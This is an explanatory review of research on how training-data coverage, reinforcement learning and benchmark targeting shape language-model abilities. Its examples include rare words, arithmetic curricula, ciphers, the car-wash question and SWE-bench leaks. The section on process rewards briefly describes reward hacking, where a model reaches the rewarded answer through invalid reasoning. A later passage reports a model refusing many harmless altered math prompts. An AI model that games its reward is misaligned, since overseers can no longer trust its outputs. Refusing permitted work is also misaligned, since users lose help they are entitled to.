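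This is reassuring only if prompts are as frequent in later use as they were in pretraining, which Chen and colleagues list as a simplifying assumption. If a job consists largely of cases missing from the pretraining data, the model will fail at much of it, and sampling more responses will not help.

A single missing skill can also make a whole task unlearnable from its final score. In the ten-stage task, 5,000 attempts would include at least one success more than 99% of the time, so RL would have something to reinforce. But suppose one stage needs a skill that pretraining barely covered, and the model passes it once in a million tries. The chance of completing the task falls to about one in 500 million, and the model will in practice never earn the reward. Scoring each stage would make the reward less sparse and help the model learn the stages before the missing one. But the model would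 still need about a million tries at that stage for every success, so examples of the missing skill would help much more than a finer score.

Common methods of choosing a model's next word can make the shortage worse. Badhe and colleagues note that these methods discard the least likely candidates, which may include the right word for a rare fact. The correct answer then never reaches the grader, even though the model gave it some probability.

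The principle limits what RL can learn early in training more clearly than what it can learn by the end. Chen and colleagues prove their result for Best-of-N, which leaves the model unchanged, and say that the minimal conditions for RL are not clear. RL changes the model during training, so the model may come to produce answers that it almost never produced at first. If it first practises each of the ten stages separately and reaches 90% on each, it will complete the whole task about 35% of the time, although it almost never did before. Coverage of whole responses is also stricter than some tasks require, because a grader that checks only the final answer will accept any reasoning that leads to it. Even so, each stage has to appear in some practice task where the model succeeds often enough to earn a reward.

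## Experiments in which the training data are known

When a commercial model fails at a task, outsiders usually can't tell whether its training included similar tasks, because companies rarely publish their data. Outsiders also can't retrain the model with some of the data removed. Researchers who train small models from scratch choose every example, so they can train two models whose data differ only in whether certain kinds of case are included. If the two models then perform differently by more than chance, the data caused the difference.

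The models below have between about 10 million and 3.4 billion parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. Frontier systems, the most capable commercial models, are far larger, and their training text is far more varied. The small experiments tend to use artificial tasks with a grader that makes no mistakes. They can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how many of a frontier model's failures it causes. A single clear counterexample can also refute a sweeping claim, such as that RL never adds an ability. The exact thresholds found in small models probably won't apply to frontier systems.

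### Rare words and rare patterns

Counting how often something appears in a model's training data, then checking how well the model handles it, tests the coverage account directly. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) did this for words. It tested 16 models from BabyLM, a contest for models trained on about as much language as a person encounters. The models had roughly 125 to 150 million parameters, and each was trained on a known collection of 10 million or 100 million words. The test swaps words between two sentences, so that a cat sleeping on a mat becomes a boat sleeping on a mat. A model passes if it gives the sensible sentence a higher probability, and guessing would score 50%.

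Models trained on the smaller collection scored 32 percentage points lower on words they had seen once than on words they had seen at least 512 times. For the larger collection, the drop was 29 points. Algayres and colleagues kept an item only if a much larger model could solve it from a single training sentence, with the target word replaced by an invented one, so the rare items were solvable. Frequency mattered less for grammar rules, such as whether "strategists" takes "analyze" or "analyzes". The drops there were only 13 and 8 points, perhaps because a model can recognise a plural ending on a noun it has hardly seen.

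Models trained on 100 million words did better on words they had seen a few times than models trained on 10 million words did on words they had seen equally often. The two groups of words differ, but the result suggests that a model learns about a rare word partly from the rest of its training text. Accuracy on the rarest words rose by about 5 points when the researchers placed a training sentence containing the word before the test sentence. The models had already trained on that sentence, so they evidently hadn't learned everything they could from it. The extra sentence lowered accuracy on more common words.

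Yamada and Sugiyama (2026), in *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization*, looked for a similar effect in models that generate molecules and other networks as sequences. On five small datasets, 83% to 100% of the models' outputs were exact copies of training examples. When the training set had more than three million molecules, copying fell to 32%, and the model ranked common fragments by frequency almost perfectly. Among the rarest tenth of fragments, however, the correlation between the model's ranking and the true one was only about 0.41, and it hardly improved as model size increased from 10.5 million to 451 million parameters.

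This is weaker evidence for the coverage account than it seems. The analysis includes only fragments that occur in at least 10% of the examples, so even the "rare" ones are common. Their frequencies are probably close enough that chance could easily change their order. The test also counts a fragment as missing if it occurs in less than 10% of the model's output. In a sample of 1,024, the size used for the small datasets, a fragment with a true frequency of 10.5% would fall below 10% about 30% of the time, even if the model matched the true frequencies exactly.

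### Training text that resembles the test

In *LongTail-Swap*, the researchers knew how often each word occurred but didn't control it. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, changed the training text itself. They measured how poorly it matched a benchmark's vocabulary with

mismatch = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the same share in the training text. The mismatch is low when the training text often uses the words that the benchmark uses. Kim and colleagues trained models with 400 million to 3.36 billion parameters on four collections of text. On all ten benchmarks, a closer match went with higher scores.

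Those collections also differ in quality and subject matter, so the researchers ran a second experiment within a single collection, DCLM. They ranked its documents by how much each one improved the match with seven benchmarks. They then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens, or word pieces, from the top 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of documents, or from all of them. Average scores on the seven benchmarks rose with each stricter selection, by about 14 points for each one-bit reduction in the mismatch. Average scores on four other benchmarks showed no trend.

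The models trained on the same amount of text from the same source, so the selection caused the gain. This supports the test-targeting account, because choosing text for its resemblance to a test raised scores on that test and not on others. The other benchmarks were about as close in vocabulary to the seven targets as each target was to the other six. Selecting text by word frequency is also a cruder form of targeting than building practice tasks that resemble a benchmark, which Sutskever says laboratories do. However, these models only assigned probabilities to answers, and vocabulary may matter less for an agent that has to carry out a job.

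### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Gaps in pretraining would matter less if RL could fill them later. The coverage principle leaves open how far it can, and researchers have tried to settle the question with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

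A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts (its pass@1) has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (its pass@128). Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@128 comes closer to measuring whether the model can solve the problem at all.

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning (RL). The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt at mathematics and programming problems, but their lead shrank as the number of attempts allowed per problem grew. Training often narrowed the range of problems they could solve, and the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current RL methods can achieve. Distillation, in which a model trains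 on the output of a stronger one, could add new patterns of reasoning.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem within 128 attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After RL, it always solves 80 of them and never solves the other 20. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 80%, while its pass@128 has fallen from 99.9% to 80%. Most users would prefer the trained model, but it can no longer solve 20 of the problems.

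Other researchers replied that the result depends on the choice of tasks. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) review the dispute in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which RL-trained models combined functions in new ways that the base model could not handle, and ProRL, by Liu and colleagues, which brought large gains on artificial reasoning tasks where base models did badly. For the opposing view, they cite a theoretical argument by Wu and colleagues that RL cannot get past the base model's limits. A later reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), takes the position in its title that RL can add capacity if training follows a curriculum, with tasks arranged in a suitable order.

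Pass@k also has weaknesses as a test of ability. If the answer is a single digit, random guessing succeeds 10% of the time and gives a pass@128 of almost 100%. But a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@128 of only 1.3%, which is barely distinguishable from the score of a model that can't solve it at all.

### Practice at the edge of a model's ability

Zhang and colleagues tried to settle the dispute with a model whose entire training they controlled. They pretrained the model, which had 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems generated by a program. The program first creates a network of quantities that depend on one another, then turns it into a story about zoo animals, schools or film festivals. The same calculation can therefore appear in different settings, and the number of arithmetic operations determines how hard a problem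 is.

The program also provides the correct value at every step, so the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if each step and the final answer were right. This keeps lucky guesses from inflating pass@128.

In the first experiment, pretraining included problems with 2 to 10 operations. Afterwards, the model could solve nearly all problems of that length within 128 attempts. It could solve some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then trained separate copies of the model with RL, each on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of difficulty.

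On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches what Yang Yue's group had found. But pass@128 on harder problems rose by up to 42% after practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations. This practice helped even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in the model's training. Rewards stopped rising when the model practiced on the easiest range or on problems with 17 to 20 operations.

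As in the ten-stage task, the model learned little from the hardest problems because it almost never solved them. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model fails on its first attempt but solves when given many. They suggest rechecking the selection as the model improves, which would automatically produce a curriculum.

This experiment refutes the claim that RL can only make a model more reliable at what it already does often, but it doesn't show RL creating a skill from nothing. The model already knew each arithmetic operation and had to learn to apply more of them in a row. Its success rate on the longest problems may also have been tiny rather than zero before RL, in which case RL amplified an existing ability. Whether RL creates an ability or amplifies one matters for theory, but much less to a user who would never make 10,000 attempts.

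The gain from RL depended on the pretraining data. When 20% of the pretraining problems came from the harder end of the range, RL raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. When pretraining included more hard problems, the base model started out better and RL improved it less.

Zhang and colleagues also used part of the computing budget for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL that trains the model to predict text close to the RL tasks. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. With larger budgets, however, RL alone reached the highest pass@128 on those problems. Mid-training and RL can therefore partly substitute for each other.

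### How much exposure a new setting needs

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of school problems in the pretraining data. Most problems were about zoos and had 2 to 20 operations. School problems had only two operations and made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. They then trained the model with RL on equal numbers of zoo and school problems at every level of difficulty.

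With 0% or 0.1% exposure, RL could not extend the model's skill to schools. With 1%, the model learned to solve school problems with as many as 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. Pretraining had included no hard school problems, but it had taught the model the basic vocabulary of schools and, through zoo problems, how to do long calculations. This supports a version of the coverage account in which training needs a few simple examples of each setting, and RL can then extend the model's skill to harder cases.

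However, 1% is not a general threshold. When the school problems in pretraining covered the full range of difficulty, a share of 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer to schools, even with no school problems in RL. When pretraining included only the simplest school problems, at a share of 1%, the model also needed school problems in RL. Transfer was minimal when school problems made up 0% or 1% of the RL problems. At 10%, pass@128 on schools rose by more than 76 points, and larger shares added little.

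It is also unclear whether the share of the data or the absolute amount matters, because Zhang and colleagues kept the total fixed. One percent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, which would be 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. If the share matters, almost every specialised job falls below the threshold, because hardly any occupation accounts for 1% of the text on the web. If the amount matters, many occupations could be well above it, although details specific to a single workplace would still be missing.

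### Rewarding the steps

Zhang and colleagues also compared outcome rewards with process rewards, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for RL. They combined the two as

R = α × R_outcome + (1 − α) × R_process

where R_outcome is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and R_process is the fraction of steps that are correct. Adding process rewards improved pass@1 by 4% to 5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The best mixture gave the outcome a weight of 0.2 and the steps a weight of 0.8. Solutions also contained fewer structural errors, and the researchers interpret the improvement as a reduction in reward hacking, since a model that earns its reward from the final answer alone can reach it by invalid reasoning.

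Part of this gain arose because the test rejected any solution with a faulty step, and process rewards trained the model on exactly that criterion. Some of the improvement may be better reasoning behind answers that were already right. The grader also had the correct value for every step, whereas developers who train models on real work usually need a person or another model to judge the steps.

A stricter reward, given only when the final answer and every step were correct, also did well. This reward is even sparser than an ordinary outcome reward, because fewer attempts earn it, and it doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong. The sparse-reward account therefore can't explain its success, and the benefit must have come from checking the steps.

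### Shifts in task, length and format

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, asked whether this lets a model go beyond its training. They built an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, trained language models in it from scratch, and tested them on material that differed from the training data in one of three ways: the task was new, the problem or its reasoning was a different length, or the question was in a different format.

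The models reasoned well on material close to their training data, but their reasoning failed on material further from it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought largely reproduces reasoning patterns from the training data, and that its success depends on how far a question departs from them. A failure caused only by a new format would be especially damaging, because the model could answer the same question in a familiar format. It would still be a capability failure, because the model can't apply its skill in the new format.

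Zhang and colleagues show that further training can move such limits. Their model failed on long problems after pretraining, but after practice on problems somewhat longer than those in pretraining, it could solve ones longer than any it had seen. Finding a model "brittle" after a particular course of training therefore doesn't establish a permanent limit on written reasoning. A failure on new material also doesn't show whether the model lacked examples or learned a rule that fitted all its examples and was still wrong.

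### How seeing more can favour the wrong rule

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, separated these two explanations by training two models on the same problems but varying how much of the working each had in context. The task was to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each whole-number result. One model used ordinary chain of thought, with all its working in a single growing text. The other, a recursive model, opened a separate context for each subproblem, solved it there, and returned only the answer. Both had six layers and about 10.65 million parameters.

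A model that can see all its earlier steps can learn a shortcut. In the expression "double 2, add 3, then subtract 3", the intermediate results are 4 and 7, and the final answer is 4. If every training expression ends by subtracting the number it has just added, the final answer always equals the first result, which remains visible in the chain of thought. A model can then get every training example right by copying that result, without learning to subtract. If a test expression ends by subtracting 1 instead, the correct answer is 6, but the model still answers 4. The recursive model can't take this shortcut because its context contains the 7 but not the earlier 4 when it performs the final subtraction.

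Yang and colleagues explain this through the length of a rule's description, L, the number of bits needed to specify it. Suppose a learner chooses the shortest rule that fits n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error rate ≤ (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

on new examples from the same source. With a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 5%, the error rate is at most 0.7%. A chain-of-thought model can imitate the recursive rule at the cost of a description that is longer only by roughly a constant factor, so its wider view does it little harm on familiar material.

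This guarantee doesn't apply to material from a different source. The shortest rule may be the shortcut, and the mistake can't be detected from the training data. Yang and colleagues prove that if a shortcut is shorter than every rule that uses only the relevant subproblem, a model that adopts a rule no longer than the shortcut will get some subproblem from its training data wrong when that subproblem appears alone.

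In one experiment, six shortcuts were built into the training data, and a chain-of-thought model and a recursive model were tested after the link between the shortcut and the right answer was broken. In one version, the model could copy a value from deep inside the calculation. Both models were perfect on familiar data. Once the link was broken, the chain-of-thought model got 7.0% of answers right and gave the copied value 92.7% of the time, while the recursive model got 87.3% right. Across all six versions, the chain-of-thought model scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the recursive model between 86.0% and 99.7%.

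In a separate experiment without planted shortcuts, both models trained on problems whose full working was at most 595 tokens long. The table shows their accuracy on longer problems.

| Length of the working, relative to the training limit | Chain of thought | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
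| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The chain-of-thought model ended up about as accurate as guessing a digit at random. These figures are less clear evidence of shortcuts than the results with planted shortcuts, because the model learned a separate marker for each position in the text. It had never practised using the markers for positions well beyond the training limit, which could cause failure without any shortcut. The recursive model mostly avoided such positions because it worked in short contexts. Its accuracy still fell on the longest problems, partly because some of its contexts were longer than any in training. When Yang and colleagues excluded these cases, its accuracy on the longest problems rose from 76.4% to 85.0%.

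The planted shortcuts are evidence against the simplest version of the coverage account. The chain-of-thought model had enough examples to learn the training task perfectly, and more examples with the same coincidence would not have helped it. A few examples in which the first result differed from the answer might have helped, because copying the first result would no longer have fitted the data. Better coverage could therefore still solve the problem, but the training data would have to include the same subproblem in different contexts as well as different subproblems. Yang and colleagues use "coverage" differently, to mean that the right rule is among those a model could learn, and they conclude that this is not enough.

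Hiding the surroundings is a safe remedy only if someone knows which parts are irrelevant. In this experiment, the training data marked where every subproblem began and ended, and each subproblem's context contained all the information needed to solve it. Ordinary work has no such markings. An agent that plans a dinner without seeing the family's calendar avoids any misleading patterns in it, but also can't find out that a child needs to be picked up from school.

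## Tests of finished models on rare, altered and fresh items

Outsiders who can't control a commercial model's training can still test it on rarer versions of familiar tasks, well-known questions with changed details, or new questions of the same kind. If the model scores lower on these, the cause is often unclear, because rare or new items may be harder as well as less familiar.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

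A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". Undoing a shift of 2 should be about as hard as undoing a shift of 1 or 3. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on shift ciphers, using prompts that named the shift and included a worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Among the other shifts, it did passably only on 13, decoding about half the sentences.

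Those three shifts are also the most common in web text. Writers use a shift of 1 to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on message boards use 13 by convention. Accuracy doesn't follow frequency exactly, because 13 is by far the most common of the three and GPT-4 did worse on it than on the other two. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents from the collection they counted.

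GPT-4's accuracy depended on how likely the decoded sentence was, as well as on the cipher. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences but only 13% of sentences with unlikely words in scrambled order. Its wrong answers could be fluent sentences. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". A system trained to predict text tends to produce likely text, even when likelihood is irrelevant to the task.

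Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly formed words from the first letters of the words in a list 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. It was right 33% of the time when multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but never when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. The difference remained when the researchers matched the correct answers across the two formulas.

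These results support the coverage account for the models of 2023, but later results complicate it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained with RL to reason step by step. The accuracy gap between common and rare versions of a task almost disappeared, but it returned when the tasks were harder, for example when every word in a list to be sorted began with "i". Accuracy also still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging on ciphers from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. Even where o1 was equally accurate on both versions of a task, it sometimes wrote far more reasoning for the rare one.

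If a model lacked the skills for a shift of 2, longer reasoning alone shouldn't supply them. The task only requires knowing the alphabet and counting, so the older models probably failed to combine skills they already had. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) supports this explanation. Its automatically generated instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. However, OpenAI hasn't published o1's training data, so practice on ciphers could also explain o1's improvement.

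### Rare words in the same kind of sentence

Rare words turn up in ordinary work. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilds a grammar test with common, rare and very rare words. The test covers 67 kinds of contrast between acceptable and unacceptable sentences, and a model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The median word in the rarest version is about 160 times less frequent than the median word in the common version, yet the accuracy of seven base models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

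The losses were much larger where the answer depended on knowing a particular word. One item requires knowing that people can readjust something but can't flounce something, so only the first verb has a passive form. When White and Arase asked models directly whether each sentence was acceptable, accuracy fell by about 15 points on one type of passive and about 18 on one type of reflexive pronoun. Accuracy stayed steady or improved on items that depended on a visible plural ending. This agrees with *LongTail-Swap*, which found that rarity affected performance on meaning more than on grammar in small models with known training data.

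People also did worse on the rarest words. Three native speakers judged pairs from 12 of the contrasts. On the contrasts where models had declined, the speakers' accuracy on the pairs they could decide fell from 97.7% to 87.7%, and the share they couldn't decide roughly doubled. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two of the three speakers had answered correctly, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so some of the original decline came from ambiguous or difficult items. But people have also seen these words less often, so the difficulty of the words doesn't count against the coverage account.

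### Why frequency is weak evidence of a coverage gap

Rare items differ from common ones in more than frequency, so if a model does worse on them, that doesn't show that more examples would help. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) used artificial languages to estimate the effect of frequency in two ways: by comparing datasets in which a feature happened to be common or rare, and by setting its frequency directly. The two estimates differed in all three of their settings, and in one the trend reversed.

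Real training data pose the same problem. The text collections that Kim and colleagues compared differed in quality as well as vocabulary. Models of the same size trained on three of them scored 73.7%, 70.2% and 60.8% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Scores were higher when the collection's vocabulary matched the test's more closely. However, from the first collection to the second, the match worsened by 0.35 bits and the score fell by 3.5 points, while from the second to the third, the match worsened by only 0.10 bits and the score fell by 9.4 points. Vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain that pattern.

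The correlation can also be real but small. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) counted how often short phrases ending in the right answer appeared in a sample of the training data for OLMo-7B, an open model. It also measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed during training. Answer frequency was the best predictor in the analysis, but it explained only about 2% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Counting exact phrases misses paraphrases, so the 2% figure probably understates how much exposure matters.

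In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) took passages from the training text of Pythia models, counted which tokens followed each passage in that text, and compared these frequencies with the models' predictions. The two matched almost exactly for 20% of a sample chosen to include passages of many lengths and frequencies, but differed considerably for many of the rest. The models had particular trouble with common passages that could continue in many ways, so frequent exposure evidently doesn't guarantee that a model learns what usually follows.

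High frequency can even cause errors. France appears about 211 million times in OLMo's training data and Brazil about 67 million times, so both are well covered. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models at different stages of training which of two countries was larger. Early in training, models tended to pick the country they had seen more often. Later they tended to pick the country named first, or the one named last. Only the larger models then learned to make the comparison.

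Picking the more familiar name makes some sense when the question is which country is larger, because larger countries do tend to get more mentions. But in the largest model Chan and colleagues studied, with 32 billion parameters, frequency was also the main influence at the earliest checkpoint on eight of nine tasks that asked for the smaller item, where the more familiar name is usually wrong. In small models, they weakened the habit by evening out how often each country appeared, but they couldn't repeat that experiment at the larger scale. Their result still shows how frequency can predict errors even when examples aren't scarce, because a model may rely on familiarity instead of the fact it needs.

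### Familiar problems with altered details

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that most laboratories once used to compare models. Two projects in 2024 tested whether high scores on it reflected a general ability to solve arithmetic problems. Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues at Scale AI created one of the tests, GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty written by people. Some model families, including Phi and Mistral, scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, according to the final version of the paper. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had trained on those problems.

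Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 problems from the GSM8K math benchmark into templates and generating 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Average accuracy fell for nearly all of the 25 models they tested. The researchers also added irrelevant details to problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five kiwis from the total, and one model lost about 65% of its accuracy on problems with such details. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

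Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, 2026) reran the name-and-number variants on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and once Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, half of the remaining significant effects disappeared. A test of only 100 problems can easily miss a small drop, so the other 12 models may also have done slightly worse on the variants. If larger numbers caused some of the drop, that part is evidence of harder problems rather than memorisation. The reanalysis didn't cover the variants with irrelevant details, where the drops were much larger.

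*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) made seven kinds of graded change to the same 100 problems. The stronger models largely handled changes in format and wording. They did worst on questions they should have declined to answer, especially those with an impossible premise. Many tests reward only answers, so training may have encouraged models to answer anyway. It isn't clear that they lacked the knowledge to recognize such questions.

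In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) made much stranger changes to problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, such as reversing the letters of every word. They explained in the prompt how to restore the text. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly kept their accuracy, while some open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost up to 54% of theirs on average. Claude Opus 4.6 also lost accuracy because it refused many of the altered prompts, but refusals aren't evidence that it couldn't solve the problems.

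The puzzles have the same answers, and Golikov and colleagues regard them as equally difficult. But unscrambling a text uses extra tokens, and they counted an attempt as a failure if it reached its token limit. To avoid this problem, a second experiment left the text unchanged and asked models to solve several unrelated problems in a row. The open-weight models became less accurate on the last problem. Its wording and difficulty hadn't changed, so the model's own earlier work must have interfered. This resembles the result for the small recursive models, which did better when each subproblem had a separate context.

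Changing a problem's meaning still lowers scores. *GSM-SEM* (2026) altered what the problems said, not just their names and numbers, and reports significantly lower accuracy in all 14 model settings it tested, including newer reasoning models. This drop is harder to interpret than one from changing only names and numbers, because the altered problems may also require harder reasoning.

### Whether to walk to the car wash

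In February 2026, social media users shared a question about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a follow-up test in which only five of 53 models answered correctly every time.

Two considerations conflict here. The short distance favours walking, but the purpose of the trip requires the car. Li and colleagues measured how much each one influenced seven open-weight models, using the score

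s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

where p is the model's probability for each answer. A positive score means that it prefers walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the car is optional. If the models had treated the car as a requirement, their car-wash scores would have been negative at every distance. Instead, the scores changed with distance in almost the same way for both trips:

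s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ

The shift δ was between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. The scores are log odds, so even the weakest shift multiplied the odds of driving by about 7. The purpose of the trip therefore influenced the models. But at 100 metres, six of the seven scored walking so far above driving that they still recommended it. They switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

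The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving, but because it had little preference for walking to begin with, not because it treated the car as essential. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was only 0.9. A shift of −2.5 brings that to −1.6, or odds of about 5 to 1 for driving. Its score still fell with distance, which should have been irrelevant.

Li and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the question. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the goal had smaller and inconsistent effects. The distance effect was 8.7 to 38 times as large as the goal effect with one kind of replacement text, and 1.2 to 19 times as large with another. The researchers therefore treat the exact ratios as unreliable and base their conclusions on the distance measurements.

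A correct answer can also come from a general preference for the more cautious and demanding option. To test for this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the best choice. In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp removes the need for a vehicle. They define selectivity as how often the model chooses the demanding option when it is necessary, minus how often it does so when it isn't. A model that always says "drive" would score 100% on the questions where driving is necessary but have a selectivity of zero.

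| Respondent | Chooses the demanding option when necessary | Chooses it when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human figures somewhat overstate people's accuracy, because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters mostly agreed. Models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

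These mistakes probably don't come from missing knowledge. *BrainBench* (2026) argues that models know a car has to be present at a car wash but fail to use the fact, because walking is usually the right way to reach somewhere nearby. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the failure to the prominence of the stated distance. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 20 trials when the prompt contained only instructions for structured reasoning, but in only six or none when the same instructions were part of a longer prompt. In all 100 trials of a repeat with the short prompt, it recommended driving and mentioned that the car had to be there.

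A better prompt may not solve the general problem, however. Li and colleagues tried three reasoning prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. A prompt may draw attention to a requirement without helping the model determine whether it applies.

The car-wash failure is therefore best described as a misleading shortcut, although the shortcut may come from uneven coverage in the training text. That text contains many short trips on which walking is sensible and probably few on which the traveller has to bring a car. Adding car-wash examples would fix the answer to that question, and may already have done so in models trained since February. To find out whether a model has learned the underlying rule, testers need new pairs of questions about other objects, where the traveller has to bring the object in only one question of each pair.

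### Giving every model the same practice

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) presents a way to measure one part of what the test-targeting account describes. Training on the test task means using knowledge of a benchmark's tasks when preparing a model, such as by including many multiple-choice questions in its training data. The researchers don't regard this as cheating.

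They compared more than 50 base models released before and after November 2023. Newer models usually train with more computing power, so the researchers fitted an equation that separates its effect from that of a model's age:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the amount above which more computing power starts to raise scores, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. This lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and more than twice that on GSM8K.

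The researchers then gave every model the same additional training, on multiple-choice questions for MMLU and worked arithmetic problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ was no longer distinguishable from zero. The simplest explanation is that the newer models had already had similar practice. Tests on two other benchmarks support this. Newer models led when the questions appeared in MMLU's multiple-choice format, but not when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers.

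This is strong evidence that practice on the task explained the newer models' lead, but practice with arithmetic problems may also teach arithmetic that is useful elsewhere. If so, the extra training closed a real gap in ability, and the result fits the coverage account just as well. To show that benchmark scores overstate ability, researchers would also need evidence that the practice helped little outside the test. The base models in the study are also old, and current models have gone through far more RL.

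### Leaked answers and faulty tests in SWE-bench

In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair 500 real faults in open-source software, and hidden tests check each repair. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop using the benchmark and published an audit of 138 tasks that its models often failed. Of these, at least 59.4% had faulty tests or descriptions. A correct repair could fail because some tests required a particular implementation that the task didn't mention, while others checked for features that nobody had requested.

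OpenAI also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce details of the original repairs, and sometimes exact wording from the tasks. The models had evidently seen some of this material in training, which isn't surprising because the code is public. This contamination raises scores, whereas faulty tests lower them. The 59.4% comes to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so they could make a model's score substantially understate its ability. However, the audit covered only tasks that models often failed, so the share of faulty tasks among the other 362 may be quite different.

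The two problems don't simply cancel out, because a faulty task can reward memory more than programming skill. When a test requires a detail that the task doesn't state, a model that works out its own fix will probably fail, while one that remembers the original fix may pass. Near the top of the scale, a gain of a few points may be weak evidence that a model has become a better programmer. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but has since audited that benchmark as well.

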